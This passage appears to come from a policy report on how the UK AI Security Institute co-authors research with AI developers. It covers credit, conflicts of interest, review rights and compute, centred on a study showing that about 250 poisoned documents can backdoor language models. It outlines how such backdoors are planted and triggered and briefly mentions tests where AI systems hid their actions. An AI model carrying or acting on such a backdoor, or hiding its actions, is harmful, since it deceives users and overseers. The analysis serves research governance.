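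| Xander Davies | AISI (also Oxford) | Core contributor; early experiments, research direction, project leadership | Conceptualization, methodology, investigation, supervision |
| Burak Hasircioglu, Ezzeldin Shereen, Carlos Mougan, Vasilios Mavroudis | Alan Turing Institute | Experimental design, analysis and discussion; ran various experiments in the appendices | Methodology, formal analysis, investigation |
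| Erik Jones | Anthropic | Advised Rando on the main experiment | Supervision |
| Chris Hicks | Alan Turing Institute | Senior adviser | Supervision |
| Nicholas Carlini | Anthropic | Advised Rando on the main experiment; senior adviser | Supervision |
| Yarin Gal | AISI (also Oxford) | Senior adviser | Supervision |
| Robert Kirk | AISI | Led the writing; project leadership; senior adviser | Writing, supervision, project administration |

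The number of authors from each institution doesn't reflect its share of the work. Six of the 13 authors were at the Turing, four at AISI and three at Anthropic. But two of the four core contributors were at AISI, with one each at Anthropic and the Turing, and both project leaders were at AISI. The contribution statement describes the work of four of the six Turing authors in a single sentence. Anthropic had the fewest authors, but one of them ran the experiment that made the study famous.

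The order of the names is more informative than the count. The four core contributors come first and the four senior advisers last, with everyone else in between. Researchers usually cite a paper by its first author, in this case Souly, who works for AISI.

Some authors would be borderline under the ICMJE criteria. Hicks and Gal receive specific credit only as senior advisers, and ICMJE gives "served as scientific advisors" as an example of wording for the acknowledgements. But senior advisers usually appear as authors in machine learning, and both men may have shaped the study more than the phrase suggests. Kirk led the writing and all the authors contributed to it, so they probably all meet the second criterion. The statement doesn't cover final approval or accountability.

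The contribution statement also leaves six of the 14 CRediT roles unassigned: data curation, funding acquisition, resources, software, validation and visualization. Resources and validation are the most important gaps for a joint paper. Computing may be much of what a company contributes, and readers cannot tell from the statement whether anyone at AISI or the Turing checked the 72 models that Rando trained.

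Responsibility for errors is clearer, at least in principle, because the team recorded who ran each set of experiments. Anyone asking why Anthropic's token total for 250 documents doesn't match its description of how the team built them would need an answer from Rando, even though the published addresses are the government's. But under ICMJE's fourth criterion, all 13 authors would have to answer for the paper's conflicting statements about whether backdoors survive post-training.

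### The filtering study compared

The pretraining-filtering paper *Deep Ignorance* has seven authors from AISI and three from EleutherAI, but O'Brien and colleagues describe a more even division of the work. Kyle O'Brien of EleutherAI led the filtering and pretraining, Stephen Casper of AISI led the attacks on the finished models and the comparison with other safeguards, and each wrote much of the paper. Four other AISI authors and Quentin Anthony of EleutherAI gave technical, logistical and writing support. Gal and Geoffrey Irving of AISI and Stella Biderman of EleutherAI were advisers, and Biderman also had the original idea.

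AISI therefore had 70% of the authors but about half of the leaders. Its majority comes mostly from people who supported or advised the project. The contact addresses again don't match the affiliations. O'Brien gives one at EleutherAI, but Casper, who is listed under AISI, gives one at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

The team was stricter about granting authorship for coordination. Jai Patel, who organised logistics between EleutherAI and AISI, is listed in the acknowledgements rather than as an author, as is Iman Syed, who helped with computing for the attacks. This fits ICMJE's rule that administrative support alone does not make someone an author. It also means that counts of joint authorship may omit the person who did most to help the two institutions work together.

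### How each institution announced the poisoning study

Each institution put itself first when describing Souly and colleagues' paper. Anthropic presented it as a collaboration between its Alignment Science team, the AI Security Institute (AISI)'s Safeguards team and the Alan Turing Institute. AISI called it "our work with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute". At Oxford, Davies and Gal posted a notice under the paper's title on 9 October 2025. It listed the study as joint work by OATML (their research group), Anthropic, AISI and the Turing, in that order. That list includes Oxford, although both of its researchers on the paper also count among AISI's four authors.

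The announcements differ more in length than in how generously they credit the other partners. Anthropic published a long account with charts, sample outputs and a description of the method. AISI's post is a few paragraphs long and directs readers to Anthropic's website or the paper. The Oxford notice also links to Anthropic's account.

In its post, AISI also gives its own staff less credit than they earned. It describes Rando's experiment ("we tested the same backdoor attack across models of four different sizes") but does not mention the language-switching or fine-tuning work, most of which Souly designed and ran. Anthropic mentions the fine-tuning result only in a clause near the end. Of the paper's two largest blocks of experiments, both institutions chose to publicise the one Anthropic ran. They probably did so for editorial reasons, because a result about pretraining 72 models is easier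 to explain and more surprising.

AISI's publications page lists Souly and 12 colleagues without affiliations, so a visitor who saw only that page could take them all for AISI staff. The page seems to follow a standard template, but here it hides the company's part in the work, which the blog post plainly acknowledges.

### Which institution the headlines named

Nine online reports, found by searching for the study, give a rough idea of how credit for it was presented to the public. Most are from technology sites, and all are in English, including one translated from German. The sample is too small and haphazard to represent the coverage as a whole.

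Three outlets named Anthropic in their headlines, and none named AISI or the Turing there. The Decoder credited the company with the discovery in *Anthropic finds 250 poisoned documents are enough to backdoor large language models*. TechRadar's headline, *How many malicious docs does it take to poison an LLM?*, continues with the words "Anthropic warns", and PC Gamer's headline describes Anthropic as revealing the result.

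The other six headlines named no institution. They appeared at heise online, CoinGeek, Techzine (*Small amount of poisoned data can influence AI models*), Expert Insights (*It’s Much Easier To Poison AI Models Than Previously Thought*), the technology site Digit (Greenberg's *Data Poisoning LLMs Is Easier Than We Thought*) and Digital Watch (*Study warns that LLMs are vulnerable to minimal tampering*), though the second line beneath Digital Watch's headline begins "Anthropic finds".

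All nine writers named the three institutions in the text, so anyone who read past the headline would have learned that the work was joint. Seven named Anthropic first. The other two, heise online and Greenberg, named AISI first, and Greenberg named Anthropic last.

Quotations also shifted credit towards Anthropic. CoinGeek and PC Gamer both quote the company in words almost identical to those in Davies and Gal's Oxford notice. The institutions had evidently shared some text, but the two outlets attributed it to Anthropic alone. Expert Insights instead quotes Mavroudis and Hicks of the Turing, two of the researchers.

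The simplest explanation is that Anthropic published the fullest account and has the most familiar name. That could bring it more credit without anyone claiming more than their share. If AISI wanted more credit, a longer post of its own covering Souly's experiments would probably have helped more than a different author order.

### Conflicts of interest

The first version of Souly and colleagues' poisoning paper has an ethics statement, a contribution statement and acknowledgements, but no conflict-of-interest statement, even in its ten appendices. A medical journal would have required one, but the paper is still a preprint, and the team could add one in a later version.

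ICMJE's *Disclosure of Financial and Non-Financial Relationships and Activities, and Conflicts of Interest* counts employment, consultancies and share ownership as relationships to declare. It treats the appearance of a conflict as seriously as a real one, because either can damage trust. The affiliations on the poisoning paper show that three authors work for Anthropic, but not whether those authors hold shares in it, as employees of AI companies often do, or whether any of the public-sector authors have financial ties to a developer.

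A conflict of interest could have pushed the results either way. Anthropic trains on web text, so it had reason to prefer that poisoning be difficult, but it also sells itself on safety and may benefit from being the one to give the warning. The team showed that fine-tuning could plant a backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo, a model made by Anthropic's competitor OpenAI. This part would be hard to call an attack on a rival, because the model was old by then and Meta's open-weight model gave the same result.

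Following ICMJE's rules on funding and data would have told readers more. ICMJE asks authors to separate money for the study from support for one person's time, and to state what part the funders played. The poisoning team acknowledges support from the British government but does not mention what Anthropic paid for. ICMJE also asks authors to say whether they had access to the study data, which matters a good deal when one company's employee runs the largest experiment. The contribution statement and acknowledgements do not show whether Souly and Kirk saw the raw results of all 72 runs or only a summary. The team released no code or data that might help attackers, which is defensible but leaves outsiders relying on the authors' word.

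RAND, an American research organisation, handled a more obvious conflict of interest differently. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked experts which security problems to tackle first. Three of the 12 authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI companies and governments. The disclosure statement names all three, says that two founded the company and own part of it, and lists the recommendations that could bring it business. It also says that Irregular's researchers helped design the interviews and the workshop. A fourth author, Everett Smith, declares that he co-founded a start-up whose product is close to the subject of one chapter.

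RAND then gave this statement to its peer reviewers before they read the paper. It asked them whether the method could favour the authors with a conflict of interest and whether the evidence supported the recommendations. None of the reviewers had a financial stake in the organisations affected.

The experts ranked specifications for security testing, one of the items that could expand Irregular's market, as the second most cost-effective. Because of the disclosure, readers know to be more sceptical of that ranking. The disclosure is incomplete, though, since it does not discuss Nicole Nichols of Palo Alto Networks, a large security company that might also gain from higher security standards.

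Gekker and colleagues needed a disclosure more than the poisoning team did, because they were recommending how others should spend money, while the poisoning team was reporting measurements. But the poisoning paper needed one too. A few sentences on shares, funding and data access would have been enough, and would have been more useful than its ethics statement for judging how far to rely on the company's part of the work.

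### Authority and technical standing

Critics of joint papers can argue that they lend a company the authority of the state, because readers tend to take a government body's involvement as a sign that someone independent has checked the findings. In the poisoning study, Anthropic's staff ran the main experiment, and the paper credits nobody with verifying it. Readers who trust the results from the 72 models more because AISI is on the first page may be relying on a check that did not happen.

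AISI's part in the work justifies some of that extra trust. Souly's experiments showed the same general pattern with other models and other backdoors, which independently supports the pattern but not the figure of 250 documents. The study doesn't certify anything Anthropic sells, so the most the company could gain is a reputation for working with governments on safety. A survey could test how much this is worth by showing people the same finding with and without AISI's name, but the nine news reports can't. The headline writers who named an institution chose Anthropic, which suggests they didn't think AISI's name would attract readers.

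The opposite claim is that joint papers give AISI technical standing that it would otherwise lack. There is some direct evidence that AISI saw it this way, since its announcement ends by inviting people excited by "leading research" to apply for jobs on its Safeguards team. A well-known result helps an institute that competes with AI companies for staff. AISI mostly earned this standing, because its people led the project and ran most of the smaller experiments. But the pretraining for the main experiment took place at Anthropic, so applicants who expect to pretrain models at that scale might not get to do so at AISI.

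The exchange probably matters more to Anthropic's reputation for independence than to AISI's reputation for competence. AISI can show its researchers' skill by working with non-profits, as it did in *Deep Ignorance*, where it shared the credit with no company. Anthropic can show technical skill on its own, as it did in its filtering study, but it cannot provide its own outside scrutiny. A government body on the author list suggests such scrutiny, but readers can learn how much there was only from the contribution statement.

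## Who may review, delay or change a paper before it is published

Prepublication review is an outside party's right to see a paper before release and to comment on, delay, change or block it. Contribution statements list who worked on a paper, but not who else read the draft or could have blocked its publication. In peer review, a journal asks independent scientists whether the work is sound. But a party with a right of prepublication review usually has something at stake, for example because the researchers studied its product.

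Employees of AISI and the developer co-write joint papers. Either organisation can therefore affect a paper by telling its own staff what they may publish, even without any rights over the other. This internal clearance may matter more than anything the two organisations have agreed.

### Rights of review, from weakest to strongest

1. Notice: the reviewer learns of the findings before release and can prepare a response, but cannot require changes.
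2. Correction of facts: the reviewer points out errors, and the authors decide what to do about them.
3. Removal of confidential information: the reviewer can make the authors take out certain material, such as the size of a commercial model.
4. Delay: the reviewer can hold the paper back for a set period.
5. Approval or veto: the authors cannot publish until the reviewer agrees.

This ranking is approximate. A delay with no end date amounts to a veto. A right to remove confidential information comes close to one if the reviewer decides what is confidential and the main result depends on that information.

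Reviewers may want changes to keep commercial secrets from competitors, to keep dangerous detail from attackers, or to protect their organisation's reputation. Most scientists would accept the first two reasons within limits, but not the third. However, one committee can handle all three with the same procedure, and a single paragraph may raise all of them. For example, a description of how someone got past a chatbot's safeguards could help attackers, reveal how the safeguards work and embarrass the company. One way to tell the reasons apart is to ask whether the reviewer would want the same cut in a paper about a competitor's model. Another is to see whether the objection ends once the company has fixed the flaw, as a security objection should.

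### The memorandums with the developers

The UK government has published a memorandum of understanding with each of the three main developers. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, and Dario Amodei signed the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* on 13 February 2025. The *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* followed in July, and the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* in December.

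| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research with AISI | Continues an existing collaboration on capabilities and security risks | May include an information-sharing programme and "exploring safety research collaborations" | Joint research, technical information exchange and priority access to models |
| Legal force | Voluntary, not binding | Voluntary, not binding | Voluntary, not binding |
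| Duration | No term given | No term given | 36 months |
| Terms on data | None | None | Compliance with privacy law, and a separate agreement before any exchange of personal data |
| Terms on publishing research or keeping it confidential | None | None | None |

None of the three memorandums gives anyone a right to see a draft, and because they have no legal force, any veto in them would be unenforceable. The Anthropic and OpenAI memorandums are "without prejudice to any binding agreements", and the Google DeepMind one extends this to "any existing or future binding agreements". Lawyers use such phrases so that a new document does not change the terms of others. The wording allows for binding agreements but does not prove that any exist.

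Terms for reviewing drafts probably exist, at least for Google DeepMind. Isaac and Larter wrote that the company would share its proprietary models, data and ideas with AISI, and a company would be unlikely to do that without a binding promise of confidentiality. Such promises often let the owner of the information check drafts for confidential material. Isaac and Larter also promised "joint reports and publications" but did not say who would approve them.

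The Google DeepMind memorandum includes protections against conflicts of interest in procurement but no similar protection for research. It states that taking part will neither help nor harm the company in future competitions for government contracts, and that neither side intends to do anything that could create such a conflict.

### Clearance inside the government

AISI has its own reasons to hold material back. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, AISI's founding document, the UK government promised "publicly accountable evaluations" but also argued that only governments can test for national security risks, because the tests require very sensitive knowledge. The need to protect that knowledge may prevent publication, even though public accountability favours it. AISI's general statement that its work is sensitive does not explain who decides whether a particular paper can be published.

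The 2026 reorganisation makes this harder to work out. DSIT signed the memorandums, but AISI now belongs to the Cabinet Office, so a draft may have to pass through a different department. The most direct way to find out would be a freedom-of-information request for AISI's clearance procedure and research agreements. The procedure would be easier to obtain than the agreements, because a department can refuse to release trade secrets or information that a company gave it in confidence.

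### Clearance inside the companies

More is known about Google DeepMind, mostly from an April 2025 Financial Times article. Investing.com's summary of it, *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), reports that the company had imposed a six-month embargo on certain papers and required researchers to get several approvals before publishing. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that papers with information useful to competitors now faced a stricter review. These rules would mainly protect commercial secrets.

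Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* also reports researchers' claims that DeepMind held back work showing Google's own models performing worse and work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's models. According to ITdaily, the company was reluctant to publish other systems' weaknesses because it did not want to seem hostile.

All these reports rely on a single newspaper article, so they do not confirm one another. Its sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Seven sources are more credible than one, though the former employees among them may have grievances.

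If the reported rules applied to safety research, Google DeepMind's authors needed the company's approval for all three papers they wrote with AISI staff in 2025. The papers were published, but they reveal little about Google's products, so the rules would have given the company little reason to object.

Tom Cunningham, an economist, left OpenAI in September 2025, frustrated by limits on what he could publish. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, which relied on Wired's unnamed sources, reports that his farewell message described his team as torn between serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm". OpenAI replied that it had only expanded the team's scope (CleanTechnica, *OpenAI Pushing Propaganda Over Research, Researchers Who Quit Argue*, 2025). A year earlier Miles Brundage, a policy researcher, had given a desire for "more freedom to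 publish" as one reason for leaving, though he also called OpenAI an exciting place for many kinds of work (*Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*). These accounts suggest that some OpenAI staff felt constrained, but they do not describe a review procedure, and neither man was working on a paper with AISI.

The reports do not cover Anthropic, which matters most for the poisoning study. Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* notes that companies generally now keep private some research they might once have shared. But it would be unfair to assume Anthropic has Google's rules.

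### Why the poisoning team published

The ethics statement in the poisoning paper is the one visible trace of a decision to release a joint paper. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that showing how easy poisoning may be could encourage people to try it. They give four reasons why the danger is limited:

- They had not demonstrated a complete attack, because they had not shown a backdoor surviving realistic post-training.
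- Other researchers had already published the attacks they used.
- Earlier work had already argued that poisoning was practical.
- They were not releasing code or data that might help an attacker.

But they argue that publicity helps defenders more than attackers, because an attacker has to choose the poisoned documents first, and the defender can then inspect both the data and the finished model. This is convincing for models that developers have yet to train, but less so for an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, because the developer cannot take it back, and a defender who doesn't know the trigger may inspect the model without finding anything.

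Anthropic gives the same argument in its post, partly in the same words. It adds that anyone who could get one poisoned web page into the training data could make the page longer. But if the number of training steps containing poison matters, as the team suspected, one very long page may not have the same effect as 250 short ones. This would depend on how the developer splits long pages and spreads the pieces through training.

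Withholding the code does little to stop someone repeating the main attack, because the paper and Anthropic's post both explain how to build a poisoned document, and a programmer could write a script for it in minutes. There is a stronger case for withholding the fine-tuning data, which included harmful questions paired with harmful answers that the team had obtained from models with their safeguards removed.

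The statement ends "and so have decided to release this work publicly". The "we" is presumably the 13 authors. They name no committee, manager or outside reviewer, and don't say whether anyone asked for changes. The similar wording in the paper and the company's post shows that Anthropic and the team agreed on the reasons, but not whether Anthropic or AISI could have refused.

The statement covers only dangerous detail. The paper shows no sign that anyone also reviewed it for commercial secrets or reputation. Carlini and Rando later published, with Hu and colleagues, an attack that survived post-training, so they can't have considered the argument that no attack had done so essential to publishing.

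### If a partner's model turned out to be poisoned

The poisoning team trained its own models, so a bad result did not embarrass any particular person or company. Suppose instead that the same 13 people discovered that a released version of Claude writes insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears, and that Souly found the behaviour using an ordinary paid account while Rando, who works for Anthropic, found the planted web pages in the training data.

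Anthropic would find out automatically, because three of the authors work there. AISI would want the company to know anyway. AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence body, published *From bugs to bypasses*, on adapting vulnerability disclosure to AI, in which a researcher reports a flaw to the maker privately and publishes after a fix or a deadline, often 90 days. The two bodies advise developers who invite such reports to define the scope clearly and to have good basic security first, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. AI minister Kanishka Narayan, quoted in Computer Weekly, likewise described AISI's job as finding vulnerabilities with developers and fixing them before wide use. It would be harder to decide whether to warn Anthropic's competitors, who may have trained on the same pages.

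A right to correct facts would give Anthropic more power than it seems to, because only the company can search Claude's training data. If Anthropic said the behaviour had some other cause, its co-authors from AISI and the Turing could not check.

A developer with the right to remove confidential information could remove the figure readers most wanted. If, to use invented numbers, a paper stated that 420,000 poisoned tokens made up 0.0000042% of Claude's training text, anyone could work out that the model had trained on 10 trillion tokens. Anthropic would have a legitimate commercial reason to cut the percentage, but the cut would also hide how small a share of poisoned text the attack needed. Everyone would presumably agree to leave out the trigger phrase until Anthropic had dealt with it.

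The length of a delay would depend on what counts as a fix. Anthropic could block the phrase on its own servers within days, but training a clean replacement model could take many months. The government might also want a delay. Its memorandum with Anthropic covers using the company's tools to help citizens reach public services. If one of those services ran on the affected model, officials would have reason to wait, both for security and to avoid embarrassment.

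Anthropic could almost certainly stop the joint paper, because ICMJE's criteria require every author to approve the final version and the company could tell its three employees not to. AISI could do the same with its staff. If the joint paper were stopped, Souly and colleagues from AISI and the Turing could still publish what she had seen through the paid account, unless a binding agreement prevented it. Without Rando's evidence, their paper could show that the backdoor existed but not how it got there.

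So the company's power over the finding would depend mostly on how the researchers obtained their evidence. A partner could also block a paper about another developer's model. If the team included Google DeepMind staff and the poisoned model were OpenAI's, the practices the Financial Times described might keep those staff from signing the paper.

### What clinical trials show about publication rights

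No one has counted publication restrictions in AI research, but medical researchers have done so for drug trials. *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* (Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues, *PLOS Medicine*, 2016) compared clinical trial plans, called protocols, with the articles that followed. It used the 647 protocols that involved a company, out of those submitted to six research ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada between 2000 and 2003. The team searched for publications up to April 2013.

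Of these protocols, 456 mentioned an agreement about publishing the results. In 393 (86%), the company had a right to block a publication or at least to review it first. Another 39 placed no constraint on the academics, and the other 24 referred to a separate document. Restrictions were more common when the company formally ran the trial (92%) than when the academics did (26%).

The team then compared protocols with published articles for the 268 trials where both were available.

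| Protocol | Published trials | Article reported a restriction | Article suggested no restriction | Article did not mention an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company could review or block | 240 | 45 | 18 | 177 |
| No constraint | 28 | 1 | 7 | 20 |

The protocols contradicted 18 of the 25 articles that suggested the academics were free to publish. Some of these authors may still have been honest. Kasenda and colleagues had planned to separate a right to review from a right to block, but they merged the two because the protocols were so ambiguous. An author who had only agreed to show the company a draft might reasonably have felt unconstrained. The team also didn't ask investigators whether companies had used their rights. The trials are old, and the researchers already had contacts with the committees. An earlier Danish study of 88 protocols, which Kasenda and colleagues cite, did try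 to isolate the right to block and found that sponsors could have prevented publication in half of the trials.

Kasenda and colleagues also found that 67% of the 388 articles they located had at least one company employee as an author. So did 14 of the 37 articles suggesting unrestricted publication. They point out that a company can influence a paper's content and the decision to submit it through an employee who is an author, whatever the protocol allows. By definition, every joint paper between AISI and a developer has such an author.

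### What silence about a veto means

The trial data suggest that the lack of a published veto clause is little evidence either way about whether the developers have a veto. The article failed to mention any agreement in 177 of 240 cases (73.8%) where a company had a right to review or block, and in 20 of 28 cases (71.4%) where it had no such right. Silence was therefore only 1.03 times as likely with a restriction as without one, which would raise an even chance of a restriction only to 50.8%.

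The exact ratio doesn't carry over to AI, and 28 is a small number. But authors in both fields usually have no reason to mention an agreement unless a journal asks, so an AI preprint that doesn't mention one should be about equally weak evidence that none exists.

The companies could probably have blocked any of the joint papers, because their employees were among the authors, but that doesn't mean they did, or that readers have seen only what the companies allowed. Anthropic let its staff publish the poisoning result. AISI also regularly publishes unfavourable findings about the companies' models on its own. Eastern Eye described tests in 2026 in which AI systems attempted cyber attacks, created fake identities and hid their actions without instructions to do so.

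These publications make it unlikely that the companies have and freely use a general veto over AISI's own reports. They are weaker evidence against narrower rights, such as the right to remove confidential details or delay a report until a fix is ready.

### What medical journals require

*Sponsorship, Authorship, and Accountability*, a 2001 joint editorial from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), opposed contracts that require investigators to get the sponsor's consent before submitting a paper. It also warned that governments can censor research they sponsor. ICMJE now tells authors to avoid agreements that interfere with their ability to publish independently "when and where they choose". Authors must report any restrictions on submitting the paper or state that there were none, and a journal may ask to see the agreement in confidence.

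Confidential inspection would suit AI research well, because a journal could check for a veto without exposing a company's terms of access. But it works only if a paper is submitted to a journal. The poisoning team has released only a preprint, so it has not had to say whether anyone held a veto.

Institutions can also refuse terms that give a sponsor control over publication. In a 2004 survey described by Kasenda and colleagues, about 85% of 107 American medical schools said they would not approve a contract that let the sponsor revise a manuscript or decide whether to publish it. AISI could adopt a similar rule for joint research and still agree to remove secrets or delay publication until a problem is fixed. Kasenda and colleagues accept some delays for a limited time, for instance while a company applies for a patent, but argue that a general appeal to confidentiality isn't enough.

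If someone blocks a paper altogether, the public never sees any disclosure it contains. For that reason, ICMJE's *Clinical Trials* makes public registration at or before the time the first patient consents a condition of publication. It encourages registration for other kinds of study but doesn't require it. AISI could register large joint experiments before they begin, withholding the title for a time if the subject is sensitive. If a paper never appeared, outsiders could then ask about the specific experiment that was registered.

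## Whose computers, models and data the research uses

A company with no right to block a paper can still stop the research behind it if the experiment needs something only that company has. Infrastructure dependence means relying on machines, models, data or staff that another party can withhold. The test is whether the work could continue if that party withdrew.

A single experiment can use compute, models, data, training code and skilled staff from different organisations. Compute is the easiest of these to replace, because any large enough cluster of suitable chips will do. A company's own model is the hardest, since only Anthropic, for example, can supply Claude. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers at any time, but it can't take back parameters that researchers have already downloaded.

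### What the poisoning study ran on

The 72 models in the main experiment were the part of the research that depended most on Anthropic. Javier Rando trained them, probably on Anthropic's machines, but this is an inference from who did the work, since Souly and colleagues do not state which machines he used. In their description of the method, they also don't name the clean training text or the training program. The poisoned documents combined opening text from the Pile, EleutherAI's open dataset, with gibberish from a token list that OpenAI publishes.

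The acknowledgements name two public machines. The team trained and tested the Pythia models on Baskerville, which the University of Birmingham runs with money from public research funders. They don't say how they used the other, Isambard-AI, a government-funded machine at the University of Bristol. They may have fine-tuned Llama on it. They could also have trained some of the 72 models there, but that seems unlikely.

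For Pythia, EleutherAI has published the code, the saved copies and the optimizer states, which are the running totals a training program uses to decide how far to move each parameter. Anyone can use all three to resume the original training exactly where it stopped. Hailey Schoelkopf, an EleutherAI staff member, helped the team with this. If EleutherAI had withdrawn, the researchers would have lost her help but kept everything else.

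The team fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public service. They used another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, to judge whether a fine-tuned model had complied with a harmful request or refused it. A different model could have done the judging, but if OpenAI had closed the fine-tuning service, no one could have obtained or repeated the GPT-3.5-turbo results. The Llama results would still have been possible, because that model is open-weight.

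If Anthropic had withdrawn before the main experiment, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute would still have had the Pythia and fine-tuning results, but not the figure of 250 documents. Anthropic depended less on the two institutes, since Rando and Nicholas Carlini later continued pretraining experiments on backdoors without AISI.

### What the two filtering studies ran on

O'Brien and colleagues describe their equipment in far more detail in *Deep Ignorance*, the filtering study by AISI and EleutherAI. They pretrained the models on 128 H100s, Nvidia AI chips, under a $476,000 contract, but don't say who paid. They thank Prime Intellect, an AI computing company, for help with hardware faults during pretraining, and CoreWeave, a cloud computing company, for donating the chips on which they developed the filters. They attacked the finished models using a publicly funded Isambard machine.

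The team trained the models with EleutherAI's own software, GPT-NeoX, on text from DCLM, a public collection of web pages. They had to get the biology papers that defined the unwanted subject from the makers of the WMDP test, who share them with people who register. The team also used commercial models at several points. For example, OpenAI's o3 picked out the questions that would not work without their answer options.

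The AISI team therefore depended on several suppliers, but none was the only possible source of something essential, except perhaps the makers of WMDP. The main constraint was money, so the researchers kept each training run short to save the rest of their compute budget for the filtered versions.

Anthropic's filtering study has no acknowledgements and does not identify the computers used. Chen and colleagues filtered Anthropic's pretraining data with the company's own classifier. Their harmful test documents came from a "helpful-only" version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not trained to refuse requests and is not sold to the public. Apart from public tests such as WMDP, Anthropic needed nothing that an outsider could have withheld.

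| Resource | Poisoning study: 72 models | Poisoning study: other experiments | *Deep Ignorance* | Anthropic's filtering study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Not stated; probably Anthropic's | Baskerville, Isambard-AI, OpenAI's servers | 128 H100s under contract, donated chips, Isambard | Not stated; presumably Anthropic's |
| Models | Trained for the study | Pythia and Llama (downloadable); GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o (OpenAI's) | Trained for the study; commercial models as tools | Trained for the study; internal versions of Claude as tools |
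| Data | Clean text not named | Mostly public, plus harmful questions and answers | Public text; biology papers on registration | Anthropic's |
| Training code | Not named | Public for Pythia | Public | Not named |
| Staff who led the training | Anthropic | AISI | EleutherAI | Anthropic |

As the last row shows, AISI took part in two studies that required pretraining models from scratch, and a partner's researcher led that work in both: Rando at Anthropic and Kyle O'Brien at EleutherAI. AISI's staff may well be able to pretrain models themselves, but neither study demonstrates this.

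### Could public machines have trained the 72 models?

Souly and colleagues don't report how much compute the main experiment used. The figures below are this report's own rough estimate, based on the model sizes and token counts they give.

Pretraining takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Each set of eight models covers every combination of size and amount of text at one dose and one seed, and one set trained on 582 billion tokens in total. Three doses and three seeds make nine sets, which together trained on about 5.2 trillion tokens, or about 2.5 × 10²³ operations. If a chip performs 3.5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about 35% of the H100's advertised maximum, training all 72 models would need about 200,000 chip-hours.

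| Model size | Models trained | Chip-hours for one model on the standard amount of text | Chip-hours for all models of this size | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600M | 27 | 34 | 1,100 | 0.5% |
| 2B | 27 | 380 | 12,000 | 6% |
| 7B | 9 | 4,700 | 42,000 | 21% |
| 13B | 9 | 16,000 | 145,000 | 72% |

Isambard-AI is usually described as having 5,448 chips. If that is right and each chip is equal to an H100, the whole machine could have done the work in about 37 hours.

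*Deep Ignorance* provides a check on this, because O'Brien and colleagues measured the computing time for their own training. One of their models took 15,632 chip-hours. Scaling that by parameters and tokens gives about 174,000 chip-hours for the 72 poisoned models, or 32 hours on all of Isambard-AI. If Rando's runs used the chips only half as efficiently as in the first estimate, the total would be 400,000 chip-hours, or about 73 hours. Failed runs and testing would add to any of these figures, but even three times the first estimate is less than five days on the whole machine.

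Isambard-AI serves researchers across the country, so one team would not get the whole machine for a day and a half. With 5% of the machine, the first estimate becomes about a month, which is a large request but not an unreasonable one. Less of the machine may also have been ready when the team needed it, since the paper came out in October 2025 and the runs must have finished some time before.

A rented cluster would also have worked. The 72 models would have taken eight or nine weeks on 128 chips, the number O'Brien and colleagues used. The cost is harder to judge. The models released from *Deep Ignorance* took about 68,000 chip-hours to pretrain, so the $476,000 contract works out to about $7 per chip-hour. That is expensive, so the contract probably also covered failed runs, tests or idle time. At the same rate, the 72 models would have cost about $1.2 million, less than 2% of AISI's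 annual funding.

Engineering skill is harder to measure. A team has to keep more than a hundred chips working together for weeks, notice when a run is going wrong and restart it from a saved copy. O'Brien and colleagues did this efficiently with public software, for models of 6.9 billion parameters. Training a 13B model on 260 billion tokens takes slightly less compute than training one of theirs, so AISI could probably have trained such a model with EleutherAI's help. Anthropic already had Rando, whereas AISI would have had to find that help and wait for it.

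AISI therefore did not strictly need Anthropic's machines for this study, but working with the company must have made it much quicker. Larger models would need far more compute, because at 20 training tokens per parameter the compute grows with the square of the model's size. Training a single 70B model would take all of Isambard-AI about three and a half days, and training nine would take about a month. One model with 500 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, would take about six months. Only a frontier developer is likely to have the chips to test directly whether 250 documents would still be enough at that size.

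### What outsiders can repeat

Dependence also makes it harder for outsiders to check a study. Souly and colleagues withheld their code and data and do not offer the trained models for download. Someone could still recreate the poisoned documents from the paper's description and repeat the most informative part of the main experiment, which trained 600M and 2B models on different amounts of clean text. Those 54 models account for less than 7% of the estimated compute, or about four days on 128 chips, which a well-funded university group could manage.

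The group would have to choose its own clean text and write its own training program. If it found that 250 documents were not enough, it would not know whether Rando had made a mistake or whether the two setups differed in some way that matters.

Publishing the 72 models would help with this, and would also let researchers test methods of finding hidden backdoors. The risk seems small, because the models are no larger than others that anyone can already download, and the worst they do is print nonsense. Anthropic might reasonably object if the models reveal how it designs or trains its commercial ones, but AISI could avoid this in future by agreeing with the company at the start to use a public design.

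O'Brien and colleagues released 18 models along with their code and training mixture, so anyone who wants to attack a filtered model doesn't need to use 15,632 chip-hours to make one. The set includes models left out of the main experiments, such as one whose much lighter filter removed only 0.94% of the pretraining documents. The researchers withheld the filtered-out text "in an abundance of caution". Withholding it may not achieve much, because anyone with the published mixture and filtering code could probably find most of it again.

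Chen and colleagues mention no release of code, data or models for Anthropic's filtering study. The easiest of the three studies to check is the one that had no staff or training data from a frontier developer.

### The 2026 dispute over access to new models

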